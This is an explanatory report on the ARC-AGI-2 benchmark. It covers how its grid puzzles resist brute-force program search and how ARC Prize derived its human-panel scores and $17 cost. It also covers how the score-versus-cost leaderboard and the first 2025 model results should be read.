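# The ARC-AGI-2 launch of March 2025 and ARC Prize's reporting of cost alongside score

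## From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2: the puzzles and their resistance to brute-force search

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark that compares artificial intelligence (AI) systems on visual puzzles made of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, released it on 24 March 2025. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond what small children have. Ordinary people can solve them, while the AI systems of early 2025 solved almost none. With the release, the Foundation also began to publish each system's cost per puzzle next to its score. Computers could solve many of the puzzles in the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, by trying enormous numbers of possible rules, and reporting cost addresses this weakness.

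Chollet published the first version together with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which he argued that AI research measured skill and called it intelligence. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it unlimited training data or by writing the necessary knowledge into the program. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent is the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge. By this definition, a test of intelligence must use tasks that nobody can practise for, and must list the knowledge it assumes. Chollet's list, which developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, covers objects and how they touch and persist, goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something.

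Each puzzle, or task, shows a few example pairs, typically two to five. A pair consists of an input grid and an output grid, each between 1 by 1 and 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. One unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then receives a test input and has to construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In a small example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, three 2 by 2 grids, each with a single coloured cell, turn into grids filled with that colour, and the test input is a fourth such grid in a new colour. Real tasks use far bigger grids. A 30 by 30 output has 10<sup>900</sup> possible answers, so a solver can't rely on lucky guesses.

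Some tasks have more than one test input, and a solver must get all of them right. It may submit two answers for each test input, a rule called pass@2 (the 2019 version allowed three). ARC Prize (2025) says in its launch announcement that it allows two because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess, and because the extra attempt also helps with unintended ambiguities and mistakes in the puzzles.

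ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set and test a system on it. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private set, but it sends those tasks to commercial models through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use a model, so some risk of leakage remains. ARC Prize uses scores on this set for its leaderboard and for the running standings of its yearly contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform. No outside party has seen the private set, which determines the final contest results. The contest's Grand Prize requires a score of 85% on the private set.

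### How brute-force search solves a puzzle

Chollet suggested in 2019 that researchers treat the corpus as a problem of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples of what they should do. A programmer first writes a library of simple grid operations. The computer combines these into candidate programs, runs each one on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. When a candidate reproduces every example output, the computer runs it on the test input and submits the result.

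A simple search program might have a library of three operations: rotate the grid a quarter turn, mirror it left to right, and crop the empty margin around the coloured cells. If the hidden rule is "cut out the shape and show its mirror image", the program first tries each operation alone. Cropping leaves the shape facing the wrong way, mirroring leaves the grid too large, and rotating fixes neither problem. The program then tries the nine ordered pairs and solves the task, because "crop, then mirror" and "mirror, then crop" both match every example.

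With three operations this is trivial. A library of *b* operations gives *b*<sup>n</sup> sequences of length *n*, so each additional step in the rule multiplies the work by the size of the library. Johan Sokrates Wind's program Icecuber, which won the first ARC contest in 2020, had 142 handwritten functions, according to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024). The figures below use a library of that size and assume, for scale, a computer that checks a million candidates per second.

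| Operations in the rule | Candidate sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,164 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 407 million | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 58 billion | 16 hours |
| 6 | 8.2 trillion | 95 days |
| 8 | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 5,200 years |

Real solvers search more efficiently than this. Icecuber stores intermediate grids in a graph and builds on them. When no result matches the example outputs exactly, it combines the closest partial results. These techniques reduce the factor by which the work grows at each step, but the growth is still exponential.

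More computing power does not cure the second difficulty, which is that infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples and most of them produce the wrong output for the test input. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), an AI company's account of its own solver, describes a task in which all three example inputs contain a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. In one test input the line is yellow and stops short of the edge, and in another it is green with the pattern on the right. A program with "red" or "left" written into it passes every example but fails the test. Imbue found that preferring shorter programs helps a little, though Chollet had already warned in 2019 that the simplest program to fit the examples would often not be the right one.

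### The faults of ARC-AGI-1

The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, and Icecuber won by solving about 20% of the private tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes Icecuber's author: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even so, brute-force search over handmade operations remained the dominant approach for the next three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's later, interactive version.

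*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the organisers pooled the 2020 entries, 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team, and that the successful entries mostly used variants of brute-force search. No single system came anywhere near 49%. The pooled figure is a generous estimate of what search could do at the time, because it counts a task if just one entry out of hundreds got it right. But it is more useful than a single system's score for judging the test, because it suggests that on nearly half the tasks a correct answer was weak evidence of reasoning. Chollet had half expected this. His 2019 paper proposed public contests partly to expose shortcuts, on the theory that competitors would quickly find any that existed.

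ARC-AGI-1 had other problems. Every major contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals very little about the hidden tasks, but entrants who keep resubmitting and adjusting to their scores can end up tuning their programs to those 100 puzzles. The public evaluation tasks also seemed to be easier than the private ones, so a result on one set was a poor predictor of a result on the other. Finally, two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, so the test could not distinguish good solvers from excellent ones. By December 2024, o3-preview, an unreleased OpenAI model, had already reached 76% at an estimated $200 per task.

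### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in 2020. The replacement tasks have larger grids, and each combines more objects and concepts. Reviewers compared candidate tasks side by side and removed overlaps, treating two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. The designers made the three evaluation sets comparable by matching human testers' success rates to within one percentage point.

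More interestingly, the new tasks combine several transformations, whereas one, such as "objects fall down", was enough for most ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe a few ways of combining them. In one public task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of its own shape. In another, objects are placed one after the other, and the position and orientation of each depend on the one before, so the solver cannot work out the last position without going through all the earlier ones. In a third, shapes stack up along the left or right side of the grid according to a cue such as the colour of their outline. Such tasks are especially hard for brute-force search. Longer rules mean more candidate programs to search, as the table above shows, and a rule with an "if" in it needs a program with a condition and a separate procedure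 for each case, rather than a simple chain of operations.

Task e3721c99, from the public evaluation set, requires the solver to interpret symbols. Its grids contain grey shapes with different numbers of holes and a key made of coloured rectangles with holes. The rule is to paint each grey shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If the key had a blue rectangle with one hole and a red one with two, a grey shape with two holes would become red. Most people will recognise the key, and the rest is counting and matching. A search program has to separate the key from the rest of the grid, pick out the connected shapes, count the holes in each, pair the counts with colours and look up the colour for each grey shape, which it can't do with any sequence of turning, mirroring and cropping.

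However, the length of a rule depends on the library. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a newer library of 91 functions, built with the help of language models from concepts in the 1,000 public training tasks. One function, "holes", returns the enclosed background regions of a grid, which reduces the hardest part of e3721c99 to a single step. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) objects to this kind of approach because every function a programmer adds is more prior knowledge, which makes the system less intelligent by Chollet's measure.

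Language models struggle with the same puzzle for a different reason. Ray (2026), in *Building an ARC-2 Solver — Part 2*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct rule in words and the grids as arrays of numbers, and the model still got almost every shape wrong except the trivial ones without holes. Adding an image and a written plan helped, but the model still miscounted. This is one person's experiment on one puzzle. Still, a conventional program can count holes in a few lines of code, so "hard for AI" covers at least two kinds of difficulty here, and a task can have one without the other.

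### How far the resistance goes

Chollet and colleagues ran Icecuber on both versions of the test. It scored 17.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set and 1.6%, or about two of 120 tasks, on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set. They regard any score below 5% as noise.

Part of the drop in Icecuber's score was guaranteed in advance, because it was one of the 2020 entries and the designers had removed the tasks those entries solved. Only the tasks that were not in the 2020 contest tested the program independently. Even on those tasks, the result concerns one library, which its author wrote for the older puzzles. Removing the tasks that old programs could solve does not show that a better-guided search, with some way of choosing which candidates to try first, will fail.

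Guided search failed at first on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that about three months of trying to get language models to write Python solutions ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks. Berman had done well on ARC-AGI-1 by having a model write hundreds of Python functions and improving on the best of them. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman wrote that this approach "hits a wall" on the new tasks because their rules were too intricate for tidy code. The next version of the solver stated its rules in plain English.

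The barrier turned out to be a limit of the models available in 2025. In February 2026, Imbue returned to Python, using a language model to propose changes to a pool of programs for at most 16 rounds, and scored 95.1% on the public evaluation set at $8.71 per task. Most of that score comes from the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reaches 88.1% without any search. Search matters more with the weaker Kimi K2.5, raising its score from 12.1% to 34.0%. The public tasks had been online for almost a year by then, so the models may have seen them in training. Imbue's method is far from brute force, because the model makes a limited number of informed guesses instead of trying every possible program.

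A solver with no neural network is a closer test of the Foundation's claim. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which evolves small programs under the guidance of pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge concepts. It solves 16 tasks in the public evaluation set (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per task. The comparison with Icecuber's 1.6% is loose, since AlexNot's developers had access to the public tasks but not the semi-private ones. Still, the result suggests that low-cost symbolic search can solve a fair number of the new puzzles when something guides it. Among contest entries in general, four teams had passed 85% on the private set by December 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

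ARC Prize conceded in the launch announcement that brute force "could eventually solve ARC-AGI" given unlimited time and resources, but added that this would not be intelligence, which finds solutions efficiently rather than exhaustively. A score alone is therefore ambiguous, because a system at 85% may have grasped the rules or may have had a very large budget. To measure intelligence in this sense, the test needs a cost limit, or at least a record of cost.

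The 2025 contest gave each entry 12 hours on four graphics processors, worth about $50, to complete 240 tasks, or three minutes and 21 cents per task. At the speed assumed in the table, three minutes is enough to check every rule of three operations and less than half of those with four. A budget a thousand times larger would extend the search by fewer than one and a half operations. With a fixed library, then, brute force fails mainly because the rules are long. The compute limit matters more when a richer library or a good guide has made the rules short enough to reach.

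Cost per task, however, differs somewhat from efficiency as Chollet defined it in 2019. His formula counted prior knowledge and practice, and he mentioned computation, time and energy only as possible later additions. Cost per task covers running a system on the test. It leaves out the labour that went into 142 handwritten functions and the examples a language model absorbed in training, so a developer can still "buy" skill in the 2019 sense by adding prior knowledge or training data before the test begins.

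## The human panel: what 100%, 60% and $17 per task mean

ARC Prize uses people as the comparison for its cost-per-task figures. The table of first results in the launch announcement has two human rows. The row labelled "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" lists a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, and the row for the panel's average lists 60%. Both list a cost of $17 per task. All of these figures come from one study of paid members of the public, but they don't all describe the same number of people.

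### The study

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly at a donated venue in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time sat in a conference room, each working alone at a computer. After a survey and a short tutorial on the interface, they spent the rest of a 90-minute session on randomly assigned candidate tasks, many of which were not included in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for every task they solved.

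The researchers counted results by test pair. Of the candidate tasks, 68% had one test pair, 29% had two and the rest had three or four, an average of about 1.35 per task. They counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt. The testers made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs and got 8,277 right, or 62%. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. An average session therefore covered about 26 test pairs, or 19 tasks, of which the tester solved about 12.

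The testers' performance had no clear statistical relationship with any of the background facts they reported, such as occupation, programming skill or fondness for puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than a trained skill. That seems reasonable, although self-reports are a coarse measure and people who sign up for an hour and a half of tests are not a random sample of the public.

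A candidate task remained eligible only if at least two people solved it within two attempts, the same number that AI systems get. The paper's chart of solvers per task shows that more than 300 of the 1,417 candidates did not meet this requirement.

The filter's exact wording is looser than the announcement suggests. According to the paper, a task advanced if two people each solved "one or more" of its test pairs. A task with two test inputs could therefore pass if one tester solved only the first and another solved only the second, even though nobody solved the whole task. An AI system with either record would fail it. This could affect up to a third of the candidates. Chollet and colleagues also describe a later check in which two outside testers "completed" every task in the three evaluation sets. If "completed" means that they got every test pair right, the check rules out this problem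 in those sets.

The researchers counted only complete solutions when they balanced the three evaluation sets. Tasks that most people found easy went into the public training set, which complicates some of the averages below.

### Why 100% is nobody's score

| Published figure | What it measures | Tasks and attempts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two testers solved | Only tasks that had passed this same filter |
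| 60% | Average human score in the launch table | The semi-private set, according to the table's notes |
| 62% | Share of attempts that succeeded | All 13,405 attempts, rejected tasks included |
| 66% | Share of attempts at test pairs that succeeded | Apparently the final tasks only |
| 75% | Success rate calculated for each task, then averaged | The final tasks, apparently with training tasks among them |

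The 100% figure follows from how ARC Prize selected the tasks. It removed every task that fewer than two people had solved, so at least two people had solved each one that remained. This shows that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle without training, but not that most people can. If nine people try a task that only one person in four can solve, there is a 70% chance that at least two of them succeed. For a task that only one person in nine can solve, the chance is still about a quarter.

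*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning by analogy, uses the same two-person rule but keeps the tasks that fail it. Of its 200 tasks, 96% pass the rule, while the average person scored 69%. Both figures come from the same people's answers, so the 27-point gap is due entirely to the method of counting.

No tester in San Diego attempted the whole semi-private set, so none could have scored 100% on it. The average participant, counting repeat sessions, attempted 33 test pairs, or about 24 tasks. If tasks were assigned at random from the 1,417 candidates, about two of those 24 would have belonged to the semi-private set. At the pace of the study, one person would need more than nine hours to attempt all 120 tasks in the set. Even someone with a 97% chance of solving each task would have only about a 3% chance of solving all 120.

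The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 in the same row of the table is the better score of the two people who tried all 100 of its private tasks. ARC-AGI-2's 100% was calculated differently, so comparing the two figures makes the new test look slightly easier for people, although the paper describes it as harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) adds that the two testers together solved all 100 tasks. Since one solved 97 and the other 98, there must have been 95 tasks that both solved. The rule behind ARC-AGI-2's 100% would therefore have given ARC-AGI-1 a human score of 95%, based on only two people.

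Pooling raises machine scores too: the 2020 contest entries combined reached 49%, more than twice the winner's score. But the leaderboard scores each AI system alone, with two answers per test input, and compares it with a human figure that draws on several people with two answers each. The panel also never had to decide which of its members was right, whereas a real team of nine people with nine different answers would have to choose two to submit.

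### How well the average person did

The other percentages are all averages, and they differ partly because they cover different tasks. The 62% includes attempts at puzzles that ARC Prize later rejected as too hard, which helps explain why the average for the final tasks is higher.

The difference between 66% and 75% is harder to explain because the paper changed how it describes the two figures. In the first version, from May 2025, Chollet and colleagues wrote that, on average, 75% of the people who attempted a final test pair solved it, and that the average tester solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. In the January 2026 version, 75% is the success rate "by task" and 66% is the share of all attempted test pairs that people solved. Under the later description, both figures could come from the same data. For example, if two out of ten people solve one task and two out of two solve another,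 averaging the two rates gives 60%, but pooling the attempts gives four out of twelve, or 33%. Neither 66% nor 75% is a good estimate for the evaluation sets if the data include the easy training tasks, as they seem to.

The 60% from the launch is the only average that ARC Prize reported for the semi-private set, which it also uses to score AI systems. ARC Prize published the figure in March 2025, before the last session in May, and did not include the counts used to calculate it.

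Critics of the leaderboard have tried to derive the average independently. They read off the paper's chart that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. With nine or ten testers per task, this gives an average human score of 53% at most. (An earlier reading of the same chart gave 4.3 people and a score below 50%, so the method is rough.)

The estimate depends heavily on the number of testers, for which the sources give different figures. The paper's text gives a range of 2 to 10 people per task, while the accompanying post gives an average of "about 9-10". Both can be true only if nearly every task had nine or ten testers, but 13,405 attempts over 1,848 test pairs average only about seven per pair. Perhaps the post counts people who received a task and left it within five seconds, or perhaps the tasks that survived had more testers than the rest. Dividing 4.8 solvers by ten testers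 gives 48%, by nine 53%, and by seven 69%. ARC Prize's 60% would require exactly eight. The published summary therefore supports only a rough range of 50% to 70%.

ARC Prize has since released data from the study on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, as arc_agi_2_human_testing. The announcement had promised data only for the public tasks, but even if the release covers nothing more, readers can use it to calculate the human average on the public evaluation set directly. That average should be close to the semi-private one, because ARC Prize matched the three sets to within a point.

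### Why people failed so often

Whatever the exact figure, people failed a large share of tasks that ARC Prize calls easy for humans. Critics have suggested that some of the puzzles may be ambiguous. If the examples fit two or three rules equally well, even a perfect solver has to guess which one the designer intended. On this view, an average near 53% might be close to the highest possible score, and an AI system that reached it would have little room left to improve.

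The two-attempt rule reduces the effect of ambiguity. A solver who sees two equally good readings can submit both, and with three, two guesses will include the right one two times in three. Later AI scores are stronger evidence that ambiguity doesn't limit an ideal solver to about 53%, because it would have limited AI systems too. Several scored far above that, and Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 85%. Ambiguity may still affect a minority of tasks, though, and the systems may have become good at guessing what a puzzle designer intends.

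The pay scheme offers another explanation. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn more by giving up on hard ones. An average session brought in about $60 in bonuses, or 66 cents a minute. Ten more minutes on a hard puzzle, with an even chance of solving it, would be worth $2.50 on average, while ten minutes on new puzzles would bring in $6.60. The timings fit this account. The median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes and the median attempt overall took 2.3, so people can't have spent very long on most of the tasks they failed. ARC Prize had asked them to take the tasks in order, and most did, but they didn't have to solve one before moving on. A six-second glance counted as an attempt, so quick skipping would also lower the average directly.

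A study of the older test, ARC-AGI-1, suggests that time pressure alone doesn't explain the human scores. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 1,729 crowd-workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each worker usually received five tasks, with no time limit on any of them. On the public evaluation set, workers averaged a success rate of 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. So people without a time limit, working on tasks that were supposed to be easier, did about as well as ARC Prize's testers in San Diego.

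Their incentives were different, however. The workers got $10 regardless of how many tasks they solved, plus a bonus of at most $1, so they had little financial reason to persist. About a quarter of those in the evaluation-set experiment did not finish. The two-attempt average could be between 52.4% and 65.4%, depending on how one assumes the dropouts would have done. Results also varied widely between people. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. For 97.8% of the 400 evaluation tasks, at least one person found the solution within two attempts, so here too the average was near 60% while the pooled score was near 100%.

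ARC Prize used this study for the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 in its launch table, but took the three-attempt figure, 64.2%, even though the table's notes describe all scores as pass@2. The two-attempt figure is 60.2%, almost the same as the 60% average on ARC-AGI-2. This seems to support the announcement's claim that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans", but the comparison is weak. LeGris and colleagues used only the first test input of each task, and their workers worked from home with different pay and no time limit. One can still fairly conclude that the average person fails many tasks on both tests.

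ARC Prize reported its next human study better. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of people who played each of 25 public puzzle games and the number who solved it. All ten players solved one game, while only two of fourteen solved another. Both games count as solvable by humans under the same two-person rule, but readers can see from the counts how different they are.

### Where the $17 comes from

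ARC Prize says the $17 reflects the attendance fee plus the $5 bonus, but has not published the calculation. The table below is this report's approximate reconstruction from the paper's totals. It converts test pairs into tasks at 1.35 pairs per task, which gives about 9,930 attempted tasks and 6,130 solved ones.

| | If every fee was $115 | If every fee was $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for 515 sessions | $59,225 | $77,250 |
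| Bonuses at $5 per solved task | $30,650 | $30,650 |
| Total pay | $89,875 | $107,900 |
| Pay per solved task | $14.66 | $17.60 |
| Pay per attempted task | $9.05 | $10.87 |
| Pay per candidate task | $63 | $76 |

Only the cost per solved task comes out near $17. An exact match is unlikely, because ARC Prize published its figure before the last session. The conversion also slightly overcounts complete solutions, because some testers solved one part of a task and failed another. The actual cost per solved task would therefore be a little higher.

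ARC Prize calculates AI costs differently, dividing the money spent on a run by the number of tasks in it, whether or not the system solved them. A $120 run of 120 tasks costs $1 per task even if the system gets every one wrong. On that basis, the human cost was $9 to $11 per task, so the $17 figure overstates it by more than 50%.

Pairing $17 with 100% understates the cost, and by more than pairing it with 60% overstates it. ARC Prize needed about seven people per candidate task to find the tasks that at least two could solve, and paid them a total of $63 to $76 per task. A consistent table would therefore list either an average person, at about 60% for $9 to $11, or a panel, at 100% for $63 to $76. The published 100% row combines the panel's score with something close to the cost of one member. The problem is visible in the table, where both human rows show $17 although their scores differ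 by 40 points.

How much the error matters depends on the AI system being compared with people. If the system costs $200 per task, it hardly matters whether people cost $10 or $70. It matters a great deal if the system costs $31 per task, which is more than the published human figure but less than half of what the panel cost.

ARC Prize wrote at the launch that the "true limit" of human cost efficiency was probably $2 to $5 per task, but that it reported $17 "to reflect the actual data we collected". It had set the fees to get people to attend, and even then only 70% of registrants came. No-shows presumably weren't paid, so turnout affected the cost mainly by pushing up the fee.

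ARC Prize gave no calculation for the lower range either. Its upper end equals the bonus, so the range may cover only payment for solutions and leave out the attendance fee. The hourly wage it implies depends on how long a task takes. The paper gives a median of 2.3 minutes for a test pair. If a whole task took that long, a person would get through 26 an hour and earn $52 to $130. But *ARC-AGI-3* puts the time for a whole ARC-AGI-2 task at about 300 seconds, which is close to a 90-minute session divided by 19 tasks. At that pace, the wage would be $24 to $60 an hour. The testers in San Diego earned about $117 to $140 an hour, including the attendance fee.

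The crowd-workers provide a rough check. They were paid $10 for five tasks, so they cost $2 per attempted task, before bonuses and the website's charges, and a little over $3 per solved task. The evaluation tasks took them 29 minutes on average, so they earned about $21 an hour. A realistic price for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is therefore $2 to $5 each, at least with online workers on modest pay. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles should cost somewhat more, if they really take longer. How much longer is uncertain, because *ARC-AGI-3* gives 30 seconds as the usual time for an ARC-AGI-1 task, whereas LeGris and colleagues measured more than four minutes per attempt even on the easier training tasks.

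## The leaderboard of score and cost, and the first results, March to June 2025

ARC Prize began to treat cost as part of the result in December 2024, three months before it released ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had invited it to test o3-preview, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers). ARC Prize ran it on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with six samples (separate chains of thought) per task and 87.5% with 1,024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the second run used about 172 times as much compute as the first.

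The extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. AI companies bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The two runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens, and both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run generated about 170 times as many samples. That is between seven and eight doublings of compute for a gain of 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

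Someone who saw only the two scores might think they came from two different systems, one clearly smarter. Chollet argued in the same post that the result was more than brute force, because no amount of compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores. The philosopher Toby Ord was less impressed. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he pointed out that brute force typically has costs that multiply for each steady gain, though he conceded that refined methods can too. Chollet's argument is strong for the 75.7%, which older models could not approach, while Ord's fits the rise from there to 87.5%, which came from more attempts by the same model.

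### One test, three prices

OpenAI never released o3-preview or set a price for it, so ARC Prize estimated its cost three times using other models' prices. The table shows the cost of the same tokens at each price.

| Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
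| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Other sources confirm the prices. *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) gives $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $600 for o1-pro. ARC Prize's post no longer shows the original figures, but *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded one of them, $6,677 for the 400 public tasks. Those tasks took 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. ARC Prize now lists the six-sample cost as $26, apparently rounding down.

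Knoop explained the tenfold increase to the news site TechCrunch, whose story BusinessGhana republished as *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. He thought o1-pro was closer to the true cost of o3 because of how much compute it used at test time, but he called it "still a proxy". If o1-pro's tokens were expensive because each billed token had extra computation behind it, applying their price to o3-preview may count some work twice, since the 33.5 million tokens already include all six samples. Using o3-pro's price has the same problem. At the $8 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for the released o3 from June 2025, the six-sample run would have cost $2.68 per task, but that is a different model, so its price is no more authoritative than the others.

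The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives another figure for the 1,024-sample run, $20,000 per task. That implies a price of about $350 per million tokens, which matches none of the three prices. The paper's figure of $200 per task for the six-sample run uses o1-pro's price, at which the larger run would cost about $34,000 per task. Someone may have mistaken the total for the whole six-sample run, $20,100 at o1-pro's price, for the larger run's cost per task.

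The repricing also changed what people concluded about technical progress. In January 2025, Ord thought o3-preview probably gave more performance for its cost than o1. In April, looking at the chart with the new prices, Ord (2025) wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend", and that its training on ARC tasks could easily explain the difference. The December 2025 price undid most of that shift, although o3-preview itself had stayed the same throughout.

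ARC Prize's post still mixes old and new prices. For the public tasks, it lists the six-sample run at $167 per task, based on o1-pro's price, and the 1,024-sample run at $1,900, based on o3-pro's. The larger run therefore appears to cost 11 times as much, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

### Reading the chart

The leaderboard that ARC Prize launched with ARC-AGI-2 is a scatter plot. Each point is a system, with its score on the vertical axis and its cost per task on the horizontal axis. The cost axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. A line that climbs steadily therefore means that cost grows exponentially as the score rises. Ord advises looking for a line that is steeper than the others or levels off at a higher score, and comparing systems only where they were tested at similar costs.

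Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do, usually low, medium or high. ARC Prize tests these models at several levels and joins each model's points with a line. The lines usually flatten as reasoning increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, whose notes also cover the two older tests. Contest entries and language models without extended reasoning appear as single points.

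The Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system beats on both score and cost. Among the systems ARC Prize listed for ARC-AGI-2 in June 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was on the frontier because it had the highest score, 8.6% at $1.93. Claude Sonnet 4 was also on it, at 5.9% for $0.49, because every cheaper system scored lower. OpenAI's o3-pro, which scored 4.9% at $7.55, was not on the frontier because o3 at high reasoning scored 6.5% for about a ninth of the cost. A green box in the top left corner of the leaderboard chart marks the target, which is human accuracy at human cost.

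Several other numbers set limits on what the chart shows or what counts as success.

| Threshold | What it governs | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per run | Inclusion on the leaderboard | $83 per task over 120 tasks |
| About $50 per submission | Contest entries on Kaggle | $0.42 per task over 120 tasks, $0.21 over 240 |
| $2.50 per task | Grand Prize, in the archived 2025 rules | $300 over 120 tasks, $600 over 240 |
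| 85% | Grand Prize | 102 of 120 tasks |
| 5% | Scores below this count as noise | 6 of 120 tasks |

ARC Prize did not apply the $10,000 cap consistently. The six-sample run of o3-preview qualified in December 2024, when its total cost was estimated at about $2,000. Recalculating the cost at o1-pro's price raised the total to $20,100, twice the cap, but the system stayed on the leaderboard at $200 per task, labelled as a preview. ARC Prize doesn't seem to have explained the exception. Using o3-pro's price later lowered the total to $2,680.

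The 1,024-sample run did not appear on the new chart. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* quotes a note under the chart that gave the $10,000 cap and described the run as "notably missing". Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the cap applies to a whole run, and this one had cost $342,000 even at the original price. Ord instead took the cap to be $10,000 per task and thought the higher price had pushed the run over it.

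The contest has two published costs per task because ARC Prize describes its budget in two ways. The leaderboard notes divide the $50 computing allowance among 120 tasks, which gives about $0.42 each, but entries in 2025 had to complete 240, so $0.21 is more accurate. The $2.50 in ARC Prize's archived rules is harder to explain. Spending that much on each task would have taken six to twelve times the allowance, so in practice the Kaggle limit constrained entries.

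### The first scores

The table gives ARC-AGI-2 results on the semi-private set, except for the ARChitects result, which ARC Prize lists as a private-set score. The third column converts each percentage into tasks out of 120.

| System | Score | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | | | |
| o3-preview (low compute) | 4% (estimate) | 5 | $200 (borrowed price) |
| ARChitects | 3% | 3.6 | $0.25 |
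| o1-pro | 1% (estimate) | 1 | $200 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.3% | 0.4 | $0.08 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.0% | 0 | $0.41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.0% | 0 | $0.29 |
| **April 2025** | | | |
| o3 (medium) | 2.9% | 3.5 | $2.52 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 2.3% | 2.8 | $0.23 |
| o3 (low) | 1.9% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| o4-mini (low) | 1.6% | 1.9 | $0.05 |
| **June 2025** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | 10.3 | $1.93 |
| o3 (high) | 6.5% | 7.8 | $0.83 |
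| o4-mini (high) | 6.1% | 7.3 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.9% | 7.1 | $0.49 |
| o3-pro (high) | 4.9% | 5.9 | $7.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8% | 4.6 | $0.81 |

ARChitects is the program of the team that won the 2024 contest. The best-known entry in the March group, o3-preview, never took the full test. ARC Prize estimated its 4% score from ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over into the new benchmark, and the $200 listed beside it is the cost from ARC-AGI-1. Using the same method, ARC Prize thought the high-compute version might score 15–20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. No one could check this because the o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different version.

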